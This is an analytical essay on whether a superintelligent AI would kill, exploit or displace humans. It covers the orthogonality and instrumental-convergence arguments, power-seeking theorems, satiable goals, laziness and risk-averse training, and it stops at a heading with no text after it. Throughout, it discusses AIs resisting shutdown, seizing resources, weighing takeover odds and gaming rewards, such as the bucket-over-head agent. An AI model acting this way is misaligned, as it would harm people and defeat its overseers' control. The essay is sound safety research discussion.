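# Would a superintelligent AI exploit humans or take all the resources of the solar system, and would people flourish if it did not?

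## What is being asked, and what is the standard argument?

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what an AI would do with humanity if it could take control of the world, but they mostly agree that it could harm people without hating them. Even Agar (2016), who expects AI developers to solve the problem of controlling their systems, accepts this point. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* compares the situation to ants on a kitchen bench, where the person who sprays them with insecticide probably does not hate them and simply finds them inconvenient. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in a line that appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which says that to an AI, people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

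The disagreement is about what would happen once a superintelligent AI was in control. It might kill people, make them work for it, take the whole solar system, or leave them a planet and go elsewhere. If it left people alone, they might live well or badly.

Superintelligence here means an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task, including strategy and engineering. A takeover happens when AIs gain effectively all power over the world against their builders' intentions. An AI is takeover-capable if it could carry out a takeover, whether or not it ever does.

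The question is relevant in late 2026 because AI systems already far exceed people in some fields. Bales gives game-playing and predicting protein structures as examples in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, and there are now more such fields. Bales also describes a loop in which AI tools help engineers build better AI tools, and the leading laboratories now use AI for much of their programming and research.

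A misaligned AI has goals that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Misalignment can be trivial or deadly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but little cause for concern. Thorstad also describes a real case from AI training, in which researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The standard argument concerns a much more serious fault, indifference, in which the AI gives human welfare no weight, positive or negative.

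### The argument in steps

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described a set of "drives", by which he meant tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then split the reasoning into two theses. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended both, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew the conclusion that existential catastrophe is a plausible default result of building such a machine. In outline:

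1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, including one in which people play no part.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
3. People hold resources, consist of resources themselves, and might interfere.
4. A takeover-capable AI that places no value on people therefore has a reason to remove or displace them, and no reason of its own to refrain.

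A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. On the *Instrumental Convergence* page of the online companion to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. Bostrom's example is the tax return. Hardly anybody has a deep urge to fill one in, but people with very different lives do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. For that reason he disliked Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests that the machine has an appetite. A system doesn't need one to pursue instrumental goals, because if it picks whatever action best serves its final goal, it will pick the useful means too.

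Step 1 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. In that sense, an AI could be brilliant and care only about calculating the digits of pi. One objection is that a truly intelligent being would see what is right and act on it. Bostrom replies that this may be true of a fully rational being, but a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty grasps moral facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

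Bostrom is explicit, though, that the thesis is only about what is possible. It leaves open which goals the AIs people build will have. He did think that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to make than one with human-like values, but he wrote that in 2012, before developers began training large AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing. Step 4 applies only to an AI "that places no value on people", so somebody who accepts every other step can still doubt that real AIs would meet that condition.

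Step 2 rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged if it were powerful enough and carelessly designed, because it couldn't play chess while switched off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The same would go for a robot with almost any other task.

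Bostrom argues that an AI would keep seeking resources even after it had enough computers to think with. With mature technology, it could turn plain matter and energy into nearly anything it had a use for, including faster computation, backup copies and stronger defences. It could also spread from star to star with little further effort after launching a single probe that built copies of itself from the material it found. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to guard the planet and to compute better ways of arranging it.

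A superintelligent AI taking the solar system's resources would begin with industrial expansion, the rapid growth of its mines, factories and power plants, first on Earth and then in space. It would probably then build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun that together capture most of its light. Earth would go dark unless the AI left a gap in the swarm. Beyond the solar system is the rest of the reachable universe, the galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to. Most galaxies are already too far away to reach because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the long-run position of humans among superintelligent AIs, gives the number still within reach as about 4 billion.

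How much a distant galaxy matters to an AI depends partly on its patience. Discounting means valuing a result less the later it comes. Someone who values 90 dollars now as much as 100 dollars next year discounts by a tenth a year. At that rate, a result fifty years away keeps about half a percent of its value, and one a century away keeps less than a thirty-thousandth. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of a person who mostly wants to win the timed chess game in front of them, and who should not spend the time amassing resources to invest in better chess. An AI with such short-term goals would have little reason to begin gathering resources from other stars.

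Step 3 brings in people for two reasons, which Bostrom gives in a footnote: humans might be threats, and they "certainly constitute physical resources". Agents can compete for resources even when their goals don't obviously conflict. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. They could agree on red cubes, but they would conflict if there were too little energy for both projects. People could also interfere with an AI by switching it off or by building a second superintelligence with other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares stress the second possibility, because the first AI might then have to divide the universe with a rival. A strong enough AI would no longer have anything to fear from people, but the land under their cities would be as useful to it as before.

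Bostrom concludes that an AI whose goal is to calculate pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits, but would destroy them once it expected that to yield more. Thorstad objects that an agent may find something useful without being willing to give up everything else for it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, disputes how far the argument supports Bostrom's claim about catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis, and thinks it predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the agents at issue here. One reply to the post *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth.

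### Five outcomes that are easy to run together

"Remove or displace" covers both a massacre and an AI that moves people off some of the land it wants and then leaves them alone. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between cases like these, and an argument that works for one may not work for another.

| Outcome | How people fare | Who decides the course of the future |
|---|---|---|
| People die | The AI kills them, or its industry destroys what they live on | AIs |
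| People work under compulsion | They survive because their labour is useful, on terms the AI sets | AIs |
| People keep a small share | They survive with, say, one planet or a sliver of sunlight | AIs |
| People keep a large share | They hold a substantial part of the reachable universe | People and AIs, each over their own part |
| People govern the AI | The AI carries out human decisions | People, or some of them |

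*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that an AI could kill people through industrial expansion alone, without deciding to kill them. In its account, an AI that built fast enough might boil the oceans or consume the biosphere for energy and material, and people would die unless the AI cared enough to keep them alive.

Bales distinguishes three conditions that surviving humans could be in. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power, such as the power to force them to work. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes. Forced labourers are dominated, and very likely incapacitated and disenfranchised too. People left with a small share of resources are disenfranchised by definition, and permanently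 disempowered if that never changes, but they might still be able to feed themselves, marry and write books. Bales notes that on some accounts the mere ability to coerce counts as domination, so an AI would dominate everyone it could coerce, even if it never gave an order.

"It will not exploit us" and "it will not take everything" are therefore different claims, because an AI would have different motives for each act. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes the distinction by comparing how people treat different animals. Species tend to die out when preserving them is expensive or they get in the way of human business. Farm animals are in no danger of dying out, but they suffer as a side effect of how people extract value from them. An AI with no use for human labour would have no motive to farm people, but it might still not leave them a habitat, since they would be like the ants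 on Agar's bench, which do no work for anyone.

An AI could also exploit people without taking all the resources of the solar system. Bales allows for an AI strong enough in some respects to seize power but weak enough in others to benefit from human work. Such an AI might have good weapons but poor robots, and it could force people to dig its mines while leaving most of the solar system untouched. A text on Omohundro's website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways such systems might get what others own. We therefore can't tell how an AI would get what people have just from knowing that it wants it.

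Even if both reassurances were true, people might not have good lives. An AI might need nobody's labour and leave people a whole planet, but still police that planet harshly. Bales notes that an AI with sufficiently ambitious goals might treat even minor human interference as worth suppressing. An AI might also harm people by pursuing a badly chosen goal for them, which would require neither forced labour nor all the solar system's resources. Agar repeats an example from Bostrom's book in which an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. MIRI's FAQ describes a machine meant to maximise happiness that finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

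*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* holds that people with a tiny share of resources could enjoy any quality of life that modest resources allow, since an AI willing to keep them at all would need little to keep them well. They would still have lost nearly everything their descendants might have become. Human control of AI would not guarantee people's welfare. Bales mentions that a small group might use AI systems to seize power over everyone else, and for most people life under that group could be worse than life on a planet that an AI had left alone.

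## Does the usefulness of resources show that an AI would take everything?

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that resources would help with most goals. The standard argument needs more than that, because it ends with an AI actually going after resources, and on such a scale that people lose their say over the future. Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often run together. From weakest to strongest, they are:

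1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much power that their success would leave humanity disempowered for good.

In his definition of instrumental convergence, Bostrom writes that some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad uses an example to show that this inference is too quick. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent may also decide that getting something useful isn't worth what it would have to give up. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't going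 to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway.

The third claim differs from the second in degree. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people pursue money in ways that badly harm others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

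Thorstad describes two faults that could lead an AI to disempower humans. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little weight to the harm of doing so. In "rapid swamping", it may give that harm considerable weight, but it values something else so much that an achievable quantity of it outweighs the harm. Such an AI could dislike disempowering people and still do it for enough paperclips. The system that slightly overvalues green tea might have neither fault. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in smaller ways. For example, one agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he knows of no case where the fault was nearly as large as the third claim requires.

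Even the third claim falls short of an AI taking everything, since permanently disempowered people might still keep the Earth.

### Counting goals on a small tree

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a standard model from machine learning, the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the moves that collect the most reward. They asked what optimal policies have in common when nobody knows which states carry the high rewards.

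A small example shows how the method works. A robot stands at a fork. One path leads to an off state, which the robot can never leave. The other leads to a corridor, from which it can go to a garden or a library and stay for good. The robot is perfectly patient, so only where it ends up matters. Suppose the off state, the garden and the library carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in any of the six possible orders.

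| Off | Garden | Library | Best choice at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. The particular numbers don't matter much. If switching off is best under some assignment of rewards, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the garden makes staying on best. Staying on is therefore best in at least as many assignments as switching off. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which a patient agent tends to avoid any single state that it could never leave, as long as it has other places to settle. They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. If the rules stayed the same but the rewards were shuffled, most versions of the game would still give the player a reason not to die at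 once, because a living player has thousands of possible futures instead of one.

The tendency is stronger when there are more end states. If the corridor also leads to a kitchen, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, and staying on is best in 18 of them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, proves a result of this kind. In its toy example, the guaranteed share of reward assignments that favour avoiding shutdown rises from a half to three-quarters. The paper also suggests that for Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million reward assignments would favour immediate death.

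Turner and colleagues define the "power" of a state in the theorem as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average, across all the goals it might have. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of one half, the average of a single draw. The corridor with two rooms has a power of two-thirds, the average of the better of two draws, if the agent is patient enough to ignore the time it spends getting there. A robot that looked only one step ahead would compare the off state with the corridor and ignore the rooms beyond, so its possible goals would split evenly between the two.

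### How far the theorem reaches

Thorstad has three objections to using this result as support for the third claim. One is that Turner and his co-authors proved something different, that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. They only conjectured that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower other agents. They define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever these are, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

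This objection succeeds, since Turner and colleagues concede most of it themselves. It weakens the argument most where an AI has already taken control. The wish to avoid shutdown could be a reason to take the off switch away from people, and perhaps to seize power to do so. Once nobody can switch the AI off, that reason no longer applies, so we can't use it to predict whether the AI would then leave people a continent, a planet or nothing. The AI might still worry, though, that people would build a rival.

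In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the off state with a large sealed region called Dreamland. The robot can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave, and every state is some harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the robot's other options are still the garden and the library, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in ten out of every twelve assignments of rewards. By the reasoning that kept the robot away from the off switch, it should now enter Dreamland and stay there.

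A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then engineers could easily fix the problem by teaching AIs about Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would treat ten ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with that reply, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will want, and the argument that an AI would avoid being switched off relied on that number.

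The reply seems right, and it weakens the theorem. It weakens the older, informal argument less, because that argument doesn't depend on counting. An AI that wants more digits of pi has a use for electricity because computers run on it, no matter how finely we divide up the alternatives.

The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would lead to other behaviour. The number of such rearrangements would matter if the AI could easily have ended up with one of them, for example after a slightly different training run. Thorstad doubts that it could. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the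 list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly raises the chance that he will commit one.

Turner and colleagues accept part of this too. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. So the count is a fair guide only for someone who knows nothing about where an AI's goals came from. Thorstad goes further and expects that a superintelligence could learn, even from quite imperfect training, that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But intelligence alone wouldn't make it care about that lesson, and whether training would make it care is a separate question.

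### What agents with random goals would do

Gallow grants the standard argument's most contested assumption, that without careful design an AI's desires would be like a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks what a perfectly rational agent with such desires would choose. In his set-up, every complete way the world could go gets its own score. All outcomes are equally likely to score well, and their scores are independent of one another.

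In a one-off choice between two options, such as seizing a power station and gardening, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping its present desires. It also leans towards acts that lead to more choices later. In Gallow's example, a game offers a different prize each day, and the agent can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, the first is the agent's favourite only one time in ten, so it will usually wait.

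These biases guarantee very little. In a decision between three acts, the agent has at least a one in four chance of choosing any given act. A bias towards further choices isn't even a bias towards survival. In Gallow's example, the agent chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so a random agent is more likely to play, at least if it makes a plan and sticks to it. A world without people might also present an AI with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on it.

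An outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

This conclusion depends heavily on how Gallow draws the AI's desires at random. If every history of the world gets an independent score, almost no random agent will want *more* of anything, and resources are useful mainly to agents that do. An AI that wants paperclips, proofs or profit has a goal with much more structure. When readers of a draft pressed him about power-seeking plans, Gallow replied that such plans are more numerous but also less predictable, so two of the biases he describes have opposite effects, and he had no idea which would be stronger. He invited anyone who disliked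 his way of drawing desires to propose a better one. That is reasonable, but doing so means making assumptions about what the AI wants, which the argument from usefulness was supposed to avoid.

Tarsney wrote partly in answer to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and he is more sympathetic to the original idea. In his model, an agent chooses between branches of a decision tree, and each branch makes certain lotteries available (sets of outcomes with a probability for each). More power means a wider choice of lotteries. If one branch offers everything that another does and something extra, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. Survival is usually such a branch, because a surviving agent can either do nothing, which has the same result as being destroyed, or do something else. If a branch widens the choice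 in every direction, as more money, energy or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to take it.

Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that there may then be no fact about which branch gives more power until we know something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On the first branch, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. On the second, it can raise the probability of any one of them to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three should take the first branch, where it can be sure of avoiding the one it dreads. An agent that longs for one outcome and finds the others worthless should take the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is a half instead of a third.

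### When absolute power is within reach

The difficulty in ranking options mostly disappears when one of them offers absolute or near-absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises its expected success, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. He concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most such agents, and that they might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it if they would otherwise have very little influence. He makes exceptions for agents that can expect an excellent result without seeking power, and for cases where seeking it would require very large sacrifices.

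He contrasts this with a crowded world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and where pursuing it is dangerous and rules out a quiet private life. In such a world, the usefulness of power may predict little about whether an agent will seek it. An AI capable of takeover is in the first situation, so the formal result most favourable to the standard argument applies to the agents that argument is about. Gallow is right that a bias doesn't make an outcome likely, but Tarsney observes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

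Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals. They might be averse to seeking power for its own sake, although someone who knew nothing about their goals would have to think an attraction to it just as likely. And one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks one agent's power comes at least partly at another's expense when they want different things and won't give way, which would probably be the case with people and a misaligned AI.

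So there is a fairly good case that an AI of this kind would be tempted to take control if it could. But an AI able to bring about any outcome could bring about one in which people keep the Earth, or the whole solar system. Power is useful to the AI because it allows the AI to bring about whichever outcome its final goals favour, so we can't infer from the usefulness of power which outcome that would be.

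### Minds with many drives

All of these models describe an agent that ranks every outcome on a single scale and picks the best. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that any real intelligence works like this. In his account, evolution gave animals many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, such as pain, taste, fear, curiosity and attachment, and nothing combines them into one score. They often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers wanting to lose weight once less hungry. Heylighen regards this inconsistency as an advantage, because an extreme course that satisfies one drive usually offends several others. He thinks that language models absorb a similar mixture of values from the text they learn from, and that obsession with one goal would make an AI less intelligent.

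Heylighen also argues that the dangerous scenarios depend on perfect maximisation, and that the computation this would require makes it physically impossible. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of some 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, too many for any computer to examine, and the real world is far more complicated. An AI that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, and replacing wood with metal to stop termites would lead to more rust.

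The computational argument does not support its conclusion. Chess programs can't examine every possible sequence of moves either, yet they beat every human player. They search selectively and use rules of thumb, a method Heylighen himself describes. An AI would not need to list every possible obstacle to notice that a second power station would be useful, or that people living on the building site were in the way.

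Grace takes a more moderate position. She agrees that nothing physical can be a perfect maximiser, and calls the systems that fall short "pseudo-agents". They lie on something like a spectrum, with a simple thermostat near one end and, towards the other, a system that buys research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Humans may not be very far along this spectrum, but she finds them similar enough to maximisers to be alarming. She also thinks companies might prefer weaker pseudo-agents. Such an AI could plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without ever considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains to increase sales. Users have some reason to want this, because an AI that pursues its goal in strange ways is hard to use safely.

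The point about many drives is therefore a serious reason to doubt that AIs will resemble the agents in the theorems, but a weaker reason to expect restraint. Humans have the mixture of drives that Heylighen admires, and he notes that their history is full of wars, coups and poisonings. He explains that evolution made people compete for resources and status, whereas developers select AI for usefulness, so it has no drive to survive or dominate. On that account, the AI's lack of certain drives protects people, and the number of drives it has matters much less. The standard argument doesn't assume a drive to survive in any case. A second drive would stop an AI from taking people's land only if taking the land conflicted with that drive. For example, an AI that wanted to make staples and drawing pins as well as paperclips would have no more reason to spare a city than one that wanted to make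 only paperclips.

### Restraint without fear of punishment

The comparison with people offers limited reassurance, because much human restraint depends on external incentives. Grace remarks that even particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable, because doing such things isn't in their interests. They may fear prison or revenge, need other people's cooperation, or expect to fail. She thinks such incentives would probably restrain fewer kinds of AI as AIs became more capable. After a successful takeover, people could no longer provide these incentives.

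In Thorstad's bank robbery example, he chooses not to rob a bank even though he has no fear of punishment. This shows that a rational agent can decline something useful. But he declines because of his other values, and an AI that gave human welfare no weight would lack the most important of them.

Gallow objects to the idea that an AI must become less restrained as it becomes more intelligent. People had told him that acquiring resources would have only small downsides for a superintelligence, so it would be willing to accept them. He answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small is already assuming something about the AI's desires. For example, an AI that loves calculating pi might hate spending even a moment on anything else, including acquiring resources.

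Gallow is right about drawbacks of that sort, but others depend on ability. Whatever an agent wants, it becomes less likely to lose a fight, or to have a mine or a power station fail, as it gets more capable. An AI that can run many copies of itself can also build mines without interrupting its calculations. For a superintelligence in full control, most of the drawbacks that don't depend on its desires would be small, and those that remained would be due to its goals. In one of Gallow's examples, an AI wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Like the player in the timed chess game, it would be foolish to hoard resources first, even if nobody threatened it, because hoarding would delay the delivery.

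Other goals could have a similar effect, such as goals that a finite amount of resources would fully satisfy, or goals that include even a little concern for people. But if an AI was patient and had an open-ended goal and no concern for people, its goal would give it no reason not to use one more asteroid, or the ground under a city.

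## Could an AI have enough and stop?

A satiable goal is one that a finite amount of resources can fully satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a diver's need for oxygen in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page from the online companion to their book. Divers whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but once they can breathe, they stop worrying about oxygen and don't go home and stockpile ever more canisters. If all of an AI's goals were like this, it might need only the output of one power station and would have no use for the rest of the solar system.

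Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would have enough and stop, because it would probably have many goals and only one of them would need to be insatiable. Someone who wants enough oxygen and also wants to improve the world has insatiable preferences overall. Similarly, an AI might meet nearly all its goals with one nuclear power station and still prefer to use the rest of the universe for the last goal.

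The more goals an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one has no upper limit. If an AI had twenty unrelated goals, and each had a 90 per cent chance of having an upper limit, the chance that all twenty did would be only about 12 per cent. This counts against Heylighen's expectation that a mixture of drives would keep an AI from going to extremes.

An AI might never stop acquiring resources, even if its goal looks easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could spend extra energy checking that the car was red, and then building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. If it wanted the car to stay red until the end of time, it might gather matter from across the universe in case aliens arrived millions of years later. The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*,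 repeats a similar example from Bostrom's book. An AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it might make more to be safe, or build ever better computers to check its count.

How much these possibilities matter depends on how much the AI still has to gain. If it is already 99.99 per cent sure that the car is red, more resources can improve its situation by at most 0.01 per cent. It would use an asteroid for that if doing so had no downside, but it would be foolish to start a war in which it might lose the car. Guarding against aliens could be worth more, since they might be a threat. But an AI that discounted the future by even 0.01 per cent a year would give almost no weight to an attack a million years away.

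A satiable AI could also want a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI might be content with one solar system or one galaxy, and that people would not automatically get the rest. It might want our solar system, and it would still face the risk that people would build a rival.

### Would a lazy AI be safer?

An AI might have large ambitions but not bother to pursue them. People are often lazy, and we don't fear that someone who only wants to lie in the sun will become a tyrant. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such laziness would be hard to reproduce in a superintelligence. Companies have little reason to try, since a lazy AI would earn them less money. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that penalising an AI in training for doing more than a problem required would produce "something like a surface patch". The AI might talk and even behave like an easily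 satisfied person, but they doubt that its laziness would last once developers had pushed it to become capable of curing cancer.

Their main reason is that they think "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable way to plan than "push it a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that would push harder". They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but it is a prediction about minds that nobody has built.

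They also argue that laziness wouldn't be enough even if developers achieved it. A very lazy person who saw an easy way to create a hard-working servant might do so to avoid ever working again. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter page from the same companion, adds that a lazy AI wouldn't mind rewriting itself to "cure" its laziness if doing so took little enough effort.

This argument applies well to an AI that merely dislikes effort, but less well to one that already has most of what it wants, because that AI could lose what it has if the servant turns out badly.

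### What an AI with nearly enough would risk

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI has some satiable goals and one insatiable goal. People let it safely keep a small share of resources, which satisfies the satiable goals almost completely, for a value of 0.99. Controlling everything would raise that value to 1. The insatiable goal adds 0.01 times the fraction of all resources the AI controls. If the AI attempts a takeover and fails, it gets nothing.

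| Outcome | Satiable goals | Insatiable goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps its small share | 0.99 | almost 0 | 0.99 |
| The AI takes over | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| The AI tries and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 1.01 × *p* on average. This exceeds 0.99 only if *p* is above 0.99/1.01, or about 98 per cent. If *p* is 90 per cent, an attempt would be worth about 0.91, so the AI would do better to keep its small share.

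Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this AI would rather have the whole universe than a small part of it. But its insatiable goal barely affects the risks it will take. It would gamble on taking everything only if its chance of success were above 98 per cent, compared with 99 per cent without that goal. An AI that had *only* the insatiable goal, and was guaranteed one millionth of all resources, would risk that share for any chance above one in a million of getting everything.

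The threshold depends on the weights. If the insatiable goal added 1 times the fraction instead of 0.01, the threshold would fall to just under 50 per cent. The threshold also depends on how safe the small share is. If the AI in the original example thought it had only an 80 per cent chance of keeping its share, it would attempt a takeover once its chance of success passed about 78 per cent.

The satiable goals provide almost no protection against an AI that is certain to win, because it can have 1.01 instead of 0.99 without risking anything. Once in control, it would lose value equal to only about a hundredth of the fraction of resources it left to people, but none of its goals would give it a reason to accept even that loss.

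In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. In their main example, an AI values a fortune of *w* dollars at 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>. A hundred dollars is then worth 0.63, five hundred dollars 0.99, and the universe no more than 1. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that people are 51 per cent likely to pay it if it cooperates. Promising it about 394 dollars is then enough to make it cooperate, and they convert this sum into a wage of about ten cents a day. Some payment will work as long as the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. They accept that this condition fails for an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning, and they hope to use deals with weaker AIs to prepare for such an AI.

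The research organisation Forethought published the proposal, and a reader of its newsletter asked whether the proposal would remove the warning signs, since an AI would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI could give an equally good warning by accepting payment to reveal that it was misaligned.

Thornley and MacAskill also consider whether a clever AI would reason its way out of such preferences. The AI would choose a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars over a 50 per cent chance of the universe. That looks foolish, but the preferences are consistent, so nobody could use them to lead the AI through a series of trades that was certain to leave it worse off, and it is hard to see what would make the AI abandon them. This is a fairly good reason to doubt that an AI would rid itself of restraint, provided the restraint comes from what it values, though developers would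 still have to produce such an AI.

Experiments suggest that developers might be able to train AIs to be risk-averse, at least partly. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four fairly small open models to behave as if they were always prompted with one. One test question gave the AI an imaginary 70,000 dollars and a choice between two gambles, either of which could lose it all: an 86 per cent chance of winning 28,000 dollars or a 78 per cent chance of winning 890,000. Thornley and MacAskill's formula favours the gamble with the smaller prize.

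When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best-trained versions of two models followed the formula 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on the original question format. For the other two models, direct training worked as well or better, and the larger of the two became too cautious after the character training. Dhoot and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which caution learned with small sums partly carried over to astronomical ones. But the sums in such questions are imaginary, and a model might behave differently if it had a real chance to take over.

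Without such training, AI developers seem to be moving in the other direction. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI's models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and measured what guaranteed payment each model considered equally good. That payment rose from about 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1 to about 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which they classify as risk-neutral. GPT-5.6 therefore treats twice as many tokens as roughly twice as good, as an AI with an insatiable goal would. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were more risk-averse, so making models more capable does not inevitably make them risk-neutral. A model's choices over 20 tokens may also be a poor guide to how it would behave with the world at stake.

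### Giving AIs what is cheap to give

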